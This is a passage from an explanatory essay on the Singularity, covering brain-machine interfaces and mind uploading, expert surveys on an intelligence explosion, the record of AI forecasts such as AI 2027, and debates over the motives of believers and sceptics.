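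Competition also doesn't decide everything. A court may insist on a human judge even if software reaches verdicts faster, and someone might want an implant for pleasure or better memory even if it doesn't make them competitive. The argument is strong against Musk's stated reason for wanting a merger, that it will let people keep up with AI, but it doesn't rule out people merging with machines for other reasons.

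### Copying a brain into a computer

Uploading a mind would avoid the slow link, since the whole person would run as software. Uploading would require a scan of the brain, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer powerful enough to run the model.

Scanning has progressed furthest. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then killed it, cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes.

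The images take up 1,600 terabytes. A human brain has more than a million times the volume, so imaging all of it at the same resolution would take about two billion terabytes. A finished map would need much less space, so storing a mind may be easier than measuring it. Zheng and Meister estimate that about 50 terabytes would be enough to record the strength of every connection in a human brain.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what a working model needs. It shows where neurons connect, but gives only indirect evidence of how strong the connections are and little about how they change as the animal learns. Hormones and other chemicals can also make the same circuit behave differently. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm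 does.

Work on the fly has given better results. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model of the fly's brain from its wiring and the chemicals its neurons probably use. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. It did so even though it treated all neurons as nearly identical and could not learn, so some behaviour evidently depends mostly on wiring. This is encouraging for uploading, but a reflex is much easier to reproduce than a memory or a personality.

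In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes what might follow if uploading worked. Companies scan a few hundred very capable people and run billions of copies of them, many at around a thousand times human speed. The economy doubles every month or so, and the era may last only a year or two. This scenario is the strongest case for a sudden change, because the first good copy could be duplicated immediately, without surgery on anyone else.

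But in Hanson's scenario, most people do not merge with machines. They retire and live on their investments while the copies do the work. Hanson assumes that engineers will not understand brains well enough to redesign them, so the copies remain recognizably human and small adjustments improve them only modestly. If so, they could eventually lose to AI that engineers can redesign freely. Hanson expected the copies to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, but the progress of language models since 2016 makes that order look much less likely.

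### How a merger could still happen

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects microscopic robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels during the 2030s and connect the outer layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud. These computers would act as extra layers of cortex, and over time most of a person's thinking would happen there. If he is right, the 10-bits-per-second estimate matters less, because the artificial part would not need spoken or typed instructions, just as the two halves of the brain communicate without them.

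A link that merged a brain with a machine might need as many connections as the one between the two halves of a human brain, which has about 200 million nerve fibres. Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes, so reaching that number would take between 17 and 18 doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace the doublings would take more than 120 years, and even at one every two years they would take 35. Kurzweil's robots would have to increase the number of connections faster than this trend, and nobody has tested anything like them in a person.

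Companies are looking for easier ways to connect brains to machines. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without placing electrodes in the brain. During brain surgery on five people, Precision Neuroscience tested a device that does not penetrate deep into brain tissue, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*. Neuralink also intends to explore implants for healthy people once it has shown that they are safe, according to *Neuralink*, a report for investors by Zou, Sehgal and Sundar. None of these companies has demonstrated that an interface makes a healthy person think better.

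The bigger uncertainty is whether AI will speed up neurotechnology. The trends in electrodes and brain maps reflect the work of human researchers, and a superhuman AI might find a much better method. It could design an implant in a day, but it would still need five years of testing in people to learn whether the implant worked safely for that long. Scanning preserved brains would avoid this delay, so an intelligence explosion might lead to uploading sooner than to safe implants.

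Adoption would take time as well. The FDA approved the first cochlear implant, which lets many deaf people hear, in 1984, and almost four decades passed before a million people had received one. If the number of Neuralink users doubled every year from 30, it would reach eight billion in 28 years. That would be very slow for a singularity, but within the lifetime of many people alive today.

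## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

AI researchers have been split over the intelligence explosion for as long as they have been surveyed about it. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 352 of them (21%) responded. Grace's team published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

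Respondents estimated how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct", and the table shows their answers. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The later figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%.

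| Answer | 2016 survey (232 answers) | 2023 survey (299 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, describes the answers as "remarkably stable since 2016". In both 2016 and 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument was likely to be correct and about half thought it was unlikely to be, although ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

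Even the 29% were not predicting an explosion, because the question was only about what "could" happen if AI did nearly all research. It did not cover whether one system or company would end up in control.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked other respondents two questions that were more precise. Both told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would eventually exist. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The typical researcher doubts a sudden takeoff but expects enormous changes within a few decades of HLMI, which fits Chalmers's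 cautious version of the argument much better than Yudkowsky's.

These surveys probably give too little weight to people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 prominent researchers from companies and universities in the summer of 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, so their views may be better informed, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress.

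Recursive self-improvement itself is less controversial. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 26% thought AI could already help build better versions of itself with little human involvement, and only 3% thought it never would. The poll is small, but it suggests that few researchers now reject the idea outright.

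### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the researchers contacted responded, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the first. The article also reports the researchers' worries about catastrophe, but no new answers about an intelligence explosion.

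The dates are no substitute for those answers. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2042 may think that progress will then accelerate sharply, or that it will continue at the same pace. An intelligence explosion could also begin well before HLMI, because AI might take over AI research years before it could do every other job. A late date for HLMI is therefore weak evidence against an early explosion.

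The predicted dates also change with the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every *task*. The gap makes little sense, since a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing how widely individual researchers disagree.

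The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, requiring AI to outperform nine-tenths of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

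An earlier question came closer to asking about speed. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. An expert could give that answer while feeling certain that progress would be slower and that a minority would disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and the institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

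### Failed predictions on both sides

Believers in the Singularity have a poor record of predicting dates. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the 20th century. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would have human-level intelligence by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2002, eight years before his date, but it did not have human-level intelligence. By 1998 Moravec had moved his date to 2040. Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In mid-2026, AI agents still could not produce research that experts would accept.

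Cautious forecasters have sometimes been right. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series, and most respondents expected human-level machines to take 50 years or more.

But sceptics have done badly at predicting what AI would soon be able to do. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) points out that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that score in July 2025. Across four benchmarks in the same tournament, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and AI experts about 25%. In a 2026 report on AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

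Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the best-known sceptic to change his mind. In that 1979 book, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Eighteen years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter always accepted that machines might match people in principle, but he thought this was too far off to worry about. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that large language models had shaken his core beliefs and that he now feared AI would soon leave humanity far behind. His reversal is evidence that a thoughtful sceptic had misjudged how hard human abilities were to reproduce, but it is little evidence for an intelligence explosion, because he was reacting to the abilities of models that people had built.

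Believers in the Singularity have mostly erred by predicting human-level AI too early, and sceptics of the 2020s by predicting success on particular tests too late. A sceptic who was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right to doubt an intelligence explosion, since the returns to research might fall quickly even while AI passed every test people set it.

### The record of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. He deserves some credit for that, but people remember the scenario partly because it succeeded, and they have forgotten many less accurate ones.

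His later scenario, AI 2027, published with four co-authors in April 2025, is more specific about an explosion. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In early 2026, he and his co-authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, although most of their descriptions of the industry were on schedule. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 49, and superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029. Progress looks much further behind the scenario in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks.

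Kokotajlo had by then moved his own forecast to around 2030. In November 2026, after METR published its study of Anthropic, he returned to his earlier date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the explosion will apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but a shift of three years and back within about 18 months shows that the available data do little to constrain the date.

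Others shortened their forecasts at the same time, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones notes that the people giving these warnings belong to a small community, and that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra are married. Many of them were reacting to the same partly redacted study. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

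In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some of them are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that anyone who needed METR's study to take the possibility seriously had ignored months of earlier evidence. AI 2027's central prediction can't be checked until the end of that year, so the grades given so far don't include it.

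### Religion, money and motive

Some critics explain why people believe in the Singularity instead of arguing that it won't happen. The philosopher John Gray treats the belief as a religious hope expressed in scientific language. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he describes Victorian spiritualists who looked for proof of life after death and Bolsheviks who hoped science would abolish death, and he places Kurzweil in the same tradition.

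The comparison fits Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough for technology to keep him alive indefinitely. It fits Kokotajlo less well, because he dreads what he predicts, although religions have prophets of doom too. But a belief with religious roots can be true. Johannes Kepler was right that the planets go round the Sun, and he favoured a Sun-centred universe partly because the Sun seemed to him an image of God.

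Money is a more practical concern. Salvaggio points out that METR published its study about two weeks before Anthropic planned to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors value a company more highly if they expect its product to start improving itself at an accelerating rate soon than if it only sells useful software.

But Anthropic also had a reason to understate the acceleration, because crossing its own threshold would commit it to costly security measures. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report did understate it. Since motive can explain either an exaggeration or an understatement, it cannot show which occurred. The idea of an intelligence explosion is also decades older than any company that profits from it.

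The motives behind a claim matter when other people can't check it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research, and the company then announces that it is. If the company would make the announcement whether or not it was true, the investor's estimate should stay at 20%. If the company would make it 90% of the time when the claim was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 27%. A strong motive makes the announcement weaker evidence for the claim, but not evidence against it. Motive hardly matters for a result that outsiders can check, such as a mathematical proof.

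Sceptics have motives too. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) explains that academic AI researchers became wary of bold predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. A professor who predicts an intelligence explosion risks looking foolish, so it is safer to say nothing. People may also find it painful to think that machines will surpass them at work they have spent their lives mastering.

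In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort doubts about the dangers of AI by the kind of mistake they think each one involves. They decline to judge whether individual sceptics have hidden motives, which is fair, but sorting arguments this way assumes that each one is mistaken. Some of the doubts they list, such as the claim that no single feature of an AI can be optimized to make it improve itself, need an answer based on evidence about how AI research works.

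### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams tries to avoid these habits in his November 2026 essay. He calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and does not claim that models merely repeat their training data, that deep learning is about to stop working, or that human minds have some ingredient no machine could copy. He doubts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world almost at once.

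Like Thorstad, Williams thinks people should start by doubting predictions of extraordinary events. But it is hard to decide which events to compare an explosion with. Forecasts of human-level AI had failed for half a century, and people were right to doubt them, but the same doubt would have misled them about AI in mathematics. Williams reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified it.

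Williams thinks no argument for scepticism is conclusive. At most, he writes, the arguments show that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and sceptics who make the strongest ones accept that believers are right about where AI is heading. That concedes little, because Good's explosion is a claim about speed and scale, and if believers are wrong about those, there will be no explosion. Williams's point matters more in practice, because governments and workers would still need to prepare for AI that took 20 years to surpass human experts.
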